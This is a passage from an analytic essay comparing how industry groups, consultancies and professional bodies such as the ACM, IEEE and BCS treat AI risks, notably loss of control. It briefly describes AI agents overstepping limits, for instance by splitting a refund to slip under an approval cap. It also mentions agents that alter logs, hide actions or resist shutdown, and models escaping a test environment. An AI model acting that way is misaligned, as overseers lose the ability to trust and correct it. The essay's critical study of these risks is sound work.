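The Partnership on AI's members include nonprofit organisations and companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google. In its 2016 founding tenets, members promised to protect privacy and security, make AI reliable, and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The programme Clarke reprints from 2018 adds the effects of AI on jobs and says systems must be "aligned with the ethics and preferences of people" they affect. The Partnership was writing about healthcare and transport there, though the wording resembles a reference to misalignment. The Partnership mostly undertook to study these problems and develop good practice, which commits member companies to very little.

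The October 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks, is more specific. Providers are expected to do more under it when their models are more capable or more openly available, and frontier models have a separate category. The responsible party is now identifiable as whoever releases the model.

The Partnership on AI made governing AI agents its first priority for 2026. It cited problems with actual products from the year before: AI therapists working without safeguards, private conversations that became public, and agents that wiped entire databases. ITI had also warned about agents, but in general terms. The Partnership's nonprofit members have no products to protect, which may explain some of the difference. The Partnership's examples are about privacy and reliability, and none involves a system that nobody can stop.

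### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and a record of work on safety. These requirements exclude most of ITI's members and nearly all of the Business Roundtable's.

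The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains which risks belong in members' frontier safety frameworks. It gives four tests:

1. The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already make possible.
2. The harm could be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars of damage.
3. There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
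4. The harm could come very quickly or be impossible to reverse.

The Forum found emerging agreement on three areas. Two are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third is loss of control, which the Forum calls "advanced autonomous behavior". It includes AI systems that act against human intentions and systems that improve themselves faster than governance can keep up. The Forum describes this risk more plainly than any of the broader associations do.

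Which risks the Frontier Model Forum listed still depended on agreement among its members. In November 2024, its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* listed only weapons and cyber risks, and said there was "not broad consensus yet" on further areas such as autonomy. The Forum added autonomy seven months later, but reported only that each member's framework covers at least two of the three areas, so a member could omit autonomy and still be part of the consensus.

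The Forum has also done much less on autonomy than on the other two. Its annual report, published six months after autonomy joined the list, gives weapons and cyberattacks as its main focus. It has workstreams on biology, cyber risk, security and frameworks, but none on autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists sixteen issue briefs, technical reports and research updates from January 2025 to September 2026. Judging by their titles:

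| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks | 7 |
| General methods, such as thresholds and outside assessments | 5 |
| Security of AI agents, distillation, incident reporting | 3 |
| Whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning | 1 |

The last of these bears directly on loss of control, because developers hope to catch a model planning something harmful by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The reports on methods may also deal with autonomy, so the count may understate the attention autonomy gets. In March 2025, members agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, including "model autonomy". A research fund that the Forum supports has paid for work on detecting deceptive AI.

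It makes sense to start with weapons and cyberattacks because governments already agree that these are dangerous, and experts in both fields know what an attack requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member's framework lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director also spoke about cybersecurity to a House subcommittee, a week before Flynn spoke to the Senate, so the two associations now overlap on that subject.

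Another part of the taxonomy shows disagreement among members. If a new model makes an attack slightly easier than rival models already do, Meta, which looks for outcomes that no existing tool could have enabled, might accept it. Anthropic might not, because it makes its first assessment against a fixed 2023 baseline. The Forum warned of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up, but also that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others carry on. It recommended neither approach and called the question open. Unlike a single company, an association can describe its members' approaches without choosing one.

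The Frontier Model Forum leaves aside discrimination, privacy, employment and concentration of power. It says many developers have broader policies for other risks, and that views of those risks may depend more on culture. That is a fair reason to leave out discrimination, which ITI and the Business Roundtable cover, but a weaker one for leaving out concentration of power, which could be severe and very hard to reverse. The Forum identifies risks largely by asking how "threat actors" might use AI, and if an AI company gained too much power, that actor could be one of the Forum's own members. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also sets aside risk governance and safety culture, the parts of risk management that concern how a developer runs itself.

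### What "controllable" means in a Chinese pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which government ministries helped set up in 2017, published a draft pledge on self-discipline in 2019. One article requires AI to be "secure and controllable", meaning that people must be able to supervise a system and promptly take over from it, to avoid the harm of losing control. The Chinese word for "secure", *anquan*, also means "safe". The phrase can mislead foreign readers because Chinese technology policy has often used it less literally, for equipment that does not leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

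The alliance therefore named loss of control in a short, general text for a whole industry, and gave a remedy that an outsider could test. Like ITI, it assumed that a person who tries to take over will succeed. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed further safety commitments from the alliance. These mostly concern how a company organises its work, such as having a safety team and testing models by attacking them. They are closer to the Forum's work than to the 2019 pledge, and a company can keep them without taking a public position on whether AI might escape control.

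### Which associations leave out severe risks

| Association | Severe risks named | Who should act | Main request to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, 2017 | Predictable misuse; need for human control | Industry in general | Research money and caution about new laws |
| ITI, 2025–2026 | Cyberattacks | Developers and government together | Funding, liability protection, one national standard |
| Business Roundtable, 2022 | None in its headings | Each company's management | Flexible rules |
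| TechNet, 2026 | "national security risks", unspecified | Congress | A federal framework |
| Partnership on AI, 2023–2026 | Risks of frontier models | Whoever releases the model | Governance of AI agents |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025–2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour | Developers | Shared information and standards |
| Chinese alliance, 2019 | Loss of control | Companies that sign | None; the pledge is for companies |

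Among industry associations, broad American business lobbies most clearly omit severe AI risks, and they omit loss of control more clearly than misuse. The Frontier Model Forum does address severe risks, and it is too simple to say that the Partnership on AI and the Chinese alliance omit them.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both ITI and the Forum. Through the Forum, they have helped to describe AI systems that act against human intentions, while ITI told senators about hackers and distillation. So ignorance can't explain why ITI left such systems out. Its wider membership and its purpose probably each explain part of the omission, since ITI exists to promote the industry and the Forum exists to work on safety. These cases don't show how much each factor matters, because the Forum has both the narrower membership and the safety mission.

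A lawmaker who heard only from ITI would have learned that AI can help hackers and that foreign adversaries are trying to copy American models, but not about severe risks. ITI could reply that it leaves those to the Forum, much as Google leaves them to its framework, but Flynn did not refer the senators to the Forum.

None of these associations warns that its own members could become too powerful. Flynn came closest when he told the senators that the European Union feared an American "kill switch" and was considering whether it relied too heavily on foreign cloud services. But he presented this as an obstacle to making American AI "the global default".

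## What consultancies tell their clients

The consultancy PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers) tells clients that AI carries a risk of "concentration of power within 1 or a few companies", which no industry association warns about. The warning appears on an undated web page about responsible AI, which also lists job displacement, the spread of autonomous weapons, AI going "rogue" and an "inability to control malevolent AI". Few issuers of AI ethics statements name as many severe risks in one place.

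Further down the same page, PwC presents the Responsible AI Toolkit it sells. The toolkit has five dimensions: governance, interpretability and explainability, bias and fairness, robustness and security, and ethics and regulation. It helps clients explain decisions and check for bias, but none of the five descriptions mentions weapons, jobs, rogue AI or concentrated power, which the first half of the page raises as risks.

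PwC's 2019 *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has the same gap. PwC wrote that AI could threaten people physically, up to "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons", and then introduced the same five dimensions. The section on robustness and security comes closest to discussing physical danger. Its main example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

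### How a principle becomes a service

A consultancy's AI ethics statement is usually part of a product it sells. The firm lists a few principles, breaks each one into risks, and pairs every risk with controls, which are checks or procedures that make the harm less likely or less serious. It may score the client on how many controls are in place, and it charges to add the missing ones.

KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a 2026 guide for risk and compliance staff, contains nearly all of these steps. KPMG divides its ten "pillars" into 18 categories of risk. Under fairness, the risk is harmful bias, and one control is training for the people who build AI systems. KPMG drafts this control for the client as an annual course followed by a test with a pass mark of 85%. The guide ends with a list of services, including a customised version of the guide.

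McKinsey's *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them* pairs risks with controls. One risk is that doctors will follow a diagnostic tool without questioning it, and the control is to train them in when to override it. PwC's *Managing the risks of generative AI* has chapters for the officers who would deal with each risk, such as the heads of information security, privacy, compliance, legal affairs and finance.

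This format helps clients by making someone responsible for each risk, but it would produce omissions even if nobody intended them. Companies have no executive responsible for the concentration of power, and no consultant can offer a control that would prevent it. Job loss would clearly fall to the head of human resources, yet PwC's guide has no chapter for that role.

In some cases, the list of risks has become part of the service. PwC's *Responsible AI*, a page on the firm's global website, does not list risks. Among other services, PwC offers to help clients build an "AI risk taxonomy", so an outsider cannot tell which risks it would include.

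### Six firms compared

The large consultancies write for different readers. Deloitte's *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI* is for clients, as are PwC's toolkit and KPMG's guide. EY's *Responsible AI principles* (2024) govern the work of its own teams. Accenture applies its seven principles to its internal systems and its work with clients. McKinsey's *Responsible AI principles* are the firm's own commitments, though the firm encourages every organisation to adopt such principles.

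The table below covers each firm's list of principles, dimensions or pillars and their short definitions, as well as Deloitte's questions for clients and KPMG's risk categories. It does not cover introductions or longer commentary. "Yes" means the firm names the risk or commits to preventing it. For loss of control, "Partly" means the firm asks only for human oversight. For job loss, it means the firm mentions only effects on employees or economic well-being. PwC has two columns because its list of risks and its toolkit differ so much.

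| | Deloitte | PwC, list of risks | PwC, toolkit | EY | KPMG | Accenture | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated | Undated | Undated | September 2024 | 2026 | Online by October 2024 | Undated |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
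| Misuse at scale | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Job loss | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The first four risks appear on nearly every list, partly because the firms consult the same standards. EY and KPMG both drew on work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. The lists also change slowly. KPMG (2023) already had ten pillars in December 2023, and EY still had its 2024 principles on its website in February 2026.

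KPMG gets its "Yes" for misuse because its guide has a category called "Threat to Humans", which covers the misuse of AI "as a threat to human life and well-being". In the guide's detailed pages, however, KPMG redescribes the threat as a lack of human intervention. It proposes a policy of disclosing AI-generated content such as deepfakes, and human moderators to answer reports of misuse or wrong decisions. Both controls are sensible, but neither would do much against someone using AI to plan an attack.

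EY comes closer to addressing misuse in its longer commentary, which warns that an attacker might repurpose an AI system to incite violence. Accenture names "workforce displacement" in its introduction but has no principle about it. Deloitte asks clients how AI will affect their employees but doesn't discuss the question further. Its page also repeats the definition of fairness, word for word, above the questions about security. This is presumably a copying mistake, and it suggests that Deloitte gave less attention to the definitions than to the services.

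Consultancies often present AI risk as harm to the client. KPMG says that biased AI can perpetuate inequality, then turns to the "legal, reputational, or financial loss" that may follow. Its description of privacy violations lists lost consumer trust, regulatory breaches and financial harm, but not the effects on the person whose data leaked. EY gives its own reputation as a reason for at least five of its nine principles. This framing probably helps compliance officers who have to ask for a budget, but it accounts poorly for harms to people outside the company that never lead to a fine or scandal for it.

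### What client surveys can pick up

Consultancies also survey executives about AI risk, and the trade press covers the results. Cybersecurity Dive, for instance, reported that three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told KPMG they worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools.

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of respondents, and cybersecurity for 72%. McKinsey's ten main findings include only two other specific risks, intellectual property infringement and loss of personal privacy. McKinsey sorts the answers into risk categories it chose, so executives who fear that AI will escape human control can register this only if one of the categories fits. The lack of any mention of this fear in the findings is therefore poor evidence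 that executives don't have it.

Survey results also depend on how a question is worded. In McKinsey's broader 2025 survey on the state of AI, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of using AI, most often inaccuracy (30%), according to *McKinsey*, a report in the trade magazine IDM. In the trust survey, only about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident. The samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, since a chatbot's wrong answer is a negative consequence that few managers would call an incident.

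The choice of respondents also affects how AI looks to clients. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of the 1,490 who answered a question about using AI in their own work, 1,078 (72%) were top executives or senior managers. Of these senior respondents, 31% reported a strain such as stress or anxiety about their careers, compared with 47% of middle managers and other employees. A survey with fewer senior people would have shown a higher overall rate of strain.

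Job loss appears in the same survey mainly as a forecast. Of all respondents, 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, up from 32% in 2025. Tinkoff and colleagues add that about twice as many respondents predicted cuts in 2025 as later reported them. The report's seven key takeaways include the workforce forecast but nothing on discrimination, security or human control.

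McKinsey's trust survey also rates how well companies have organised their work on responsible AI. Its maturity scale has four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive programme, and the average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. A company could reach the top level while using AI where it shouldn't, because the scale doesn't assess the decision to use AI.

Organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI had higher scores and were far more likely to credit AI with more than 5% of their operating profit. McKinsey takes this as evidence that such spending is "not a tax on innovation" but helps to create value. The evidence is weak, because companies that already make money from AI can afford larger programmes, and a score that rewards having a programme will tend to rise with the money spent on one.

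### AI agents and the word "control"

Once clients began to use AI agents, the consultancies had to write about systems that take actions. PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical airline whose agents answer customers and refund tickets. An agent might paste a passenger's details into a public search engine, or employees under pressure to work fast might start skipping their checks on refunds. PwC's remedies include giving each agent the least access it needs, logging what it does with sensitive data, and requiring a person to approve any refund above $200.

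By 2026 McKinsey was warning clients that AI systems could be "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying the wrong thing, for example by taking unintended actions or misusing tools. It added agent governance as a fifth dimension of its maturity model. PwC's *The next wave of responsible AI* deals with agents that shop for consumers, who want protection from unauthorised purchases and to be able to override an agent's decisions at any point. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* advises that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the consequences of its actions.

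Most of this guidance on unauthorised action and human override is ordinary access control, the long-established practice of deciding who may use which system and for what. Access control depends on the limits holding and the override working, so it does not address what happens when they fail and nobody can put things right, which is when loss of control begins.

Suppose the agent in PwC's airline example has a $200 limit and pays a $600 refund in three parts. PwC also advises comparing agents' decisions with those of employees, which might well expose the split payment. PwC has no advice for a case where the agent has also altered the logs, because it doesn't consider agents that hide what they do. It does suggest appointing a second agent as a "security specialist" to approve the first one's searches, but if both run on the same model, they may well share the same fault.

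Writing for PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) warn in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* that agents can take a series of individually authorised actions that add up to a risk no single system's controls would catch. For example, one agent might raise a customer's credit limit and another might ship goods because of the new limit, with each staying inside its permissions. The client has then lost track of what its agents are doing together, but it could still stop them, so this too falls short of loss of control.

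Access limits still help against the severe risk, because an agent that cannot reach the payment system can do less damage there, whatever it is trying to do. A client who follows PwC's advice therefore gets some protection from a danger that the advice never describes. But the advice gives the client's staff no reason to look out for that danger. If they have heard only about leaks and mistakes, they may report a software bug when an agent is concealing its actions. Microsoft's draft code for its own models, by contrast, explicitly forbids hiding actions from human auditors.

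Consultancies treat misuse similarly. PwC notes in *The rise — and risks — of agentic AI* that criminals use agents for phishing, malware and fraud, and recommends simulated attacks to find a company's weak points. These tests protect the client from criminals. Whether criminals could use the client's own AI products to harm other people is a separate question, which matters more to a company that sells such products than to an airline.

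### Selling the remedy

Consultancies have a conflict of interest because they sell the remedies they recommend. Deloitte offers both to design a client's controls and to provide an "independent" assessment of the client's AI risks. If a client bought both services, Deloitte would be assessing its own work.

This conflict does not give a consultancy a reason to hide severe risks. Frightening clients can be good for business, and PwC did write about malevolent AI. But a firm earns nothing more from a risk unless it can sell a way to reduce it, which may be why PwC discusses rogue AI on its web page but not in its toolkit.

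The firms also sell help with adopting AI, and this may distort their advice more. PwC tells readers that for most organisations "stepping back isn't an option". Deloitte promises governance that will "foster, rather than stifle, innovation". Sometimes the right advice is not to use AI, and a firm that hopes to install the system is badly placed to give it. Consultants also can't easily present job loss as a risk to a client that may want AI in order to cut its payroll.

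The firms can reasonably reply that guidance for deployers should cover what deployers can change. An insurer cannot retrain the model it rents, so twenty pages on dangerous capabilities would waste its compliance department's time and might distract from a claims system that underpays some customers. This justifies leaving out most of what a frontier safety framework contains.

It does not justify the other omissions nearly as well. Employers decide how many people to dismiss and whether to retrain them, so job loss is within a deployer's power. Deployers also decide what an agent may access and whether staff can shut it down without its cooperation. KPMG already advises clients to set up alerts for malfunctions and to deactivate a system where necessary. It could add in a sentence or two that the system might resist being switched off and that the client should test the switch.

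Clients can partly address even concentration of power. KPMG tells them to keep exit plans so that they can move their systems to another provider. It presents this as protection against disruption, but being able to leave also makes it harder for a supplier to dictate terms. McKinsey's principles include diligence in choosing vendors, which could easily extend to asking developers how they handle the severe risks that clients can't handle themselves.

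### Little independent evidence

Researchers have paid these frameworks little attention. The largest survey of corporate documents from 2026, by Saeri and colleagues, excluded marketing material and advice telling other companies how to manage AI risks. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of what companies acknowledge about their own risks, but it leaves out most of what a consultancy publishes about AI risk.

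Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. They found that toolkits and guidelines have become more common but often do not fit the particular product or the way a team works. Any framework that a firm sells to both banks and airlines could plausibly have the same weakness, though the review does not single out consultancies' products.

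Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Researchers can use interviews to learn whether employees use a toolkit and what they think of it, but interviews are a poor way to find out whether it prevents harm. PwC says its own research shows that companies investing in responsible AI could have fewer adverse incidents and higher revenues, but buyers will have trouble finding an independent second opinion.

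## How professional bodies turn AI risk into duties of their members

Professional bodies turn an AI risk into something that an individual member has to do, whereas consultancies turn it into a control that a client can buy. They write this way because their power is over their members. If a lawyer files a brief that cites court cases a chatbot invented, the authorities that license lawyers can punish the lawyer but not the company that made the chatbot. Professional bodies therefore look for a moment at which a member could have prevented the harm and write an instruction for it, such as to check an output, keep information confidential or refuse a task.

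Professional bodies can turn the risks of inaccuracy and loss of privacy almost fully into duties of their members. A false statement usually goes through a professional's hands before it reaches a court or a patient, and many secrets leak because somebody typed them into an AI system. Concentration of power does not come from a single act like these. Thousands of engineers, lawyers and accountants might each do competent, lawful work for the same AI company until banks and ministries all depend on it, without any of them breaching a duty.

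### What lawyers, doctors and accountants must do

The American Bar Association (ABA) published its first formal ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. WashU Law's *Legal Ethics* lists six areas that the opinion covers and matches them to the ABA's existing rules of conduct.

| Existing duty | What it means for a lawyer who uses AI |
|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and check its output |
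| Confidentiality | Keep clients' secrets out of tools that might disclose them |
| Communication | Tell clients about the use of AI where it matters to them |
| Candour towards the court | File no invented cases or false statements |
| Supervision | Make sure that colleagues and staff follow the same rules |
| Reasonable fees | Charge for the time spent, not the time that the tool saved |

The opinion is advisory, but nearly every state has based its binding rules on the ABA's, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. All six duties are older than generative AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI "does not create new ethical duties" and only puts old ones in a new setting. The guidance therefore covers a risk only if an old duty applies to it. Even discrimination, which company principles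 nearly always mention, is not one of the six areas.

AI agents make it harder to manage risk through members' duties. According to NetForLawyers, the State Bar of California updated its guidance in May 2026 to cover agents, and stressed that lawyers cannot delegate legal judgement and must manually review any filing or decision that an AI generates. This treats an agent much like a junior colleague whose drafts need checking. Review works for a document that hasn't been sent, but it works less well when an agent has already emailed the other side, because the lawyer can't take the email back.

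Accountants have a similar duty to check. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many national accountancy bodies adopt or adapt, added provisions on technology in 2023. An accountant who intends to use the output of any technology, whether a spreadsheet or a chatbot, must first determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose.

The American Medical Association's 2023 principles cover bias, privacy, transparency and oversight. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists doctors. But it also says it will campaign to limit doctors' liability for using AI, and it asks a good deal of developers and health insurers. The association lobbies for doctors as well as advising them, so it has a reason to pass some duties on to others.

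These professions have little reason to discuss AI that escapes human control, because surgeons and tax accountants, like a consultancy's clients, can do nothing about the goals of a frontier model.

Still, a professional body can create a duty about a harm that no single member causes. In April 2026, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) announced a new code of conduct with guidance on how members should keep their integrity and accountability when they use tools such as AI. For the first time, the code also requires every member to give the environment full regard in their decisions, on a par with health and safety. No single engineer causes climate change, and one bridge hardly affects it, but ICE still made it a duty by requiring members to consider the harm rather than prevent it.

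A professional body could treat severe AI risks in the same way. It might ask an engineer who installs AI in a waterworks to consider whether staff could still run the plant without the AI, and whether the city could ever change suppliers. The duty would be weak, because it is hard to prove that someone failed to fully consider a risk, but members would know that their profession considers these risks important.

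### The ACM's general duties and specific ones

Computing professionals build AI systems, so it is harder to argue that they cannot influence severe risks. The ACM's code of ethics (2018) does not mention loss of control, but some of the code's general duties would apply to that risk.

| Risk | What the ACM's code asks of members | Does it name the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do not discriminate, on 13 listed grounds or any other inappropriate one; avoid creating systems that disenfranchise or oppress people | Yes |
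| Loss of privacy | Collect the minimum of personal data, let people consent, take special care when merging data | Yes |
| Misuse at scale | Secure systems against misuse; consider not building one if misuse is predictable | Misuse, but not its scale |
| Dangerous capabilities | Take "extraordinary care" over machine learning; if future risks are unpredictable, reassess often or do not deploy | No |
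| Loss of control | The same, and report any signs of risk | No |
| Concentration of power | For leaders, set policies for fair access to systems that society has come to rely on | No |

Under the code, an engineer who tests an AI agent and notices that it has deleted the record of its own actions must report this. If managers ignore the report, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The rule on unpredictable systems is stricter. Developers can't reliably predict what a new frontier model will do, so a literal reading would require them to keep reassessing every such model for as long as anyone uses it, or else not release it. That would demand more of a company than most of its own principles do.

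The engineer has to recognise the missing record as a sign of danger, though, and the ACM code offers little help with this. It even warns that "capricious or misguided" reporting can do harm, which is sensible but gives an unsure engineer a reason to keep quiet. The ACM is far more helpful on privacy. In one of its worked examples, a medical researcher named Quinn has software that links anonymous genetic, clinical and social media records, and wants to publish the source code so that others can look for bugs. The ACM explains that this might help somebody identify the patients, and advises Quinn's team to consult the ethics board first and to consider sharing the source code only on request. The ACM could easily write an equally detailed example about an agent that hides its actions.

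The ACM's later principles on generative AI, which its technology policy committees issued in June 2023, open with a much graver warning. In the introduction, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), the committees wrote that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice".

Thirteen principles follow, and most of them do not match that warning, largely because they were written before it. The committees had declared existing safeguards inadequate, yet nine of the principles come from their own earlier statement, which the ACM (2022) had released the previous October. Four of the nine are adapted. That statement was about algorithms that make or recommend decisions, such as whom to hire, and it deals with transparency, explanation, security and similar topics.

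The four new principles cover limits of use, ownership, control of personal data, and correctability. The one on limits comes closest to the warning, but in it the ACM mainly calls for law and regulation, which a programmer can't provide. The ACM uses "correctability" to mean public repositories where people can note a system's errors, not the ability to correct a system that resists. In a briefing that summer, the ACM also called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response to the large-scale risks of generative AI. The association therefore recognises severe risks, but it addresses governments when it writes about them and has not worked out what those risks require of its own members.

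### The chapter missing from IEEE's guidance

The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), from the engineers' body IEEE, includes a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. An outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017) lists it as the fourth chapter of the second draft, a year later. The first edition, published in 2019, does not have the chapter.

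| Chapter | Draft of December 2016 | First edition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From principles to practice | None | 8 pages |
| General principles | 7 | 19 |
| Embedding values in AI systems | 14 | 29 |
| Methods for ethical research and design | 13 | 16 |
| Safety of artificial general intelligence | 7 | None |
| Personal data | 12 | 14 |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | None |
| Economic and humanitarian issues; later, sustainable development | 9 | 29 |
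| Law | 6 | 71 |
| Classical ethics | None | 32 |
| Well-being | None | 22 |
| Affective computing (AI and human emotions) | None | 20 |
| Policy | None | 13 |

The chapters together grew from 80 pages to 273, but the two that dealt most directly with severe risks disappeared. IEEE said in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" it could not include three committees' chapters, on general intelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality (headsets and simulated worlds). It added that these chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had passed review.

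Lack of time is a believable explanation up to a point. The chapter on headsets would not have been suppressed for being too alarming, so its omission along with the other two suggests a real backlog. But the chapters on general intelligence and weapons had existed in draft for more than two years, while the committees on classical ethics, well-being, affective computing and policy had no chapter in the 2016 draft and still finished in time. Even if time did run out, that doesn't explain why the chapters on general intelligence and weapons needed longer. They may have been harder to agree on, or their volunteers may have been busier.

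The committee had written that unintended behaviour becomes "increasingly dangerous" as AI systems grow more capable, and that safety may be difficult to add to them afterwards. Few issuers of AI ethics statements have made this argument, and the first edition drops it, although designers could act on it by building in safety from the start. The first edition instead has a principle called "Awareness of Misuse", under which creators must guard against "all potential misuses and risks". This is so broad that it gives engineers little idea where to look. The summary does call on governments and industry to identify the decisions they should never delegate to AI, and to keep effective human control over them.

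The lost chapter on weapons also identified "significant loopholes" in professional codes generally. A code holds members to certain standards but often fails to hold the things they build to the same ones. An engineer who lies to a client breaks the code, but it is much less clear whether an engineer breaks it by training an agent that turns out to lie. This gap matters for loss of control, which is largely about what a system does after its makers have behaved properly.

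### The BCS letter against "AI doom"

In 2023 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, published a letter with more than 1,300 signatures that begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". In it, BCS and the signatories predict that AI will do good if people make the right "critical decisions" about how to develop and use it. That condition is hard to reconcile with the opening claim, which rules out the worst outcome whatever people decide.

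BCS was replying to two other letters. One, from March 2023, called for a pause in developing powerful AI. According to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, it also suggested that superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". In the other, the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".

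BCS opposed a pause, arguing that some countries and companies would ignore it and that "bad actors" would gain an advantage. It proposed instead that "licensed and ethical professionals" create and manage AI under standards that apply across borders, and that regulation cover how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signatories did not believe in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

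The argument against a pause is reasonable, but it addresses how to respond to a danger, not whether the danger exists. It also uses one severe risk to argue against acting on another, since bad actors gaining an advantage in AI matters mainly if AI can do great harm in the wrong hands. Parmar's remark about robot overlords misses the opposing view. IEEE's draft chapter warned about capable systems that behave in ways nobody intended and are hard to make safe afterwards, and such systems need not be evil.

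Professional standards would help against careless or dishonest developers, but much less with a problem that careful developers do not know how to solve. Few firms have more AI expertise than OpenAI, yet its models escaped a test environment. The escape was far less serious than human extinction, but it shows that expertise does not guarantee control. A rule that covers only the use of AI might also miss an accident during testing, before release.

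BCS kept to its remedy in 2024, when it recommended that everyone in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional, with supported ways to report unethical leadership. Better protection for whistleblowers would help against nearly every risk discussed here, including the severe ones. BCS registers IT professionals, so it stands to gain from the proposal, much as consultancies gain from the controls they recommend.

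For all its faults, the letter does show that some issuers leave out existential risk because they don't believe in it.

### Customers in place of society

Ethics codes usually describe duties as owed to society. In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) tested how far the wording of 15 codes on AI, data and computing supports that description. Five of the codes came from companies and ten from associations, and together they ran to 43,771 words. Seven researchers coded the texts by hand, and their impressions were then checked against counts of the words used.

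| | Five corporate codes | Ten association codes |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 20,250 | 23,521 |
| "Consumer", "customer", "client" and similar | 122 | 27 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Words for people in general | 1,560 | 1,791 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 77 | 76 |

Washington and Kuo conclude that the codes substitute customers for society, promising to benefit everyone but describing obligations to the people who buy or use the product. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores how risky it would be to release someone who has been arrested. A prison department might buy it to save money and protect the public. But the person it wrongly scores as dangerous is not a customer, and neither are most of the people who would suffer if criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital.

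The counts support this conclusion better for companies than for professional bodies. Relative to document length, companies used customer words about five times as often as professional bodies did, while both groups referred to people in general at almost the same rate. The data broker Acxiom used "consumer" most often, so part of the gap may come from a single document about marketing data. The ACM's code, also in the sample, says that "all people are stakeholders in computing" and that the needs of the less advantaged deserve priority, which is close to what Washington and Kuo ask for.

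Their ten associations also include the Future of Life Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaign about AI and do not regulate members. Reviews of AI principles often do the reverse and file professional bodies under non-governmental organisations. Either way, a figure for "associations" is weaker evidence about engineers' and programmers' own bodies than it seems.

Washington and Kuo also point out that some of the advice in these codes suits a consultant, who can turn down a job, whereas most technologists are employees whose employer has the final say over what they build. This matters more for severe risks than their previous point. The codes contain little about the employer. An ACM member who refuses to work on an unsafe system has followed the code, but the company can give the work to somebody else.

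### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A professional duty has an effect only if members act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM's code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text.

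All participants then read 11 short dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based many of these on questions that programmers had posted online, about topics such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and whether to report a problem. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

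One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not.

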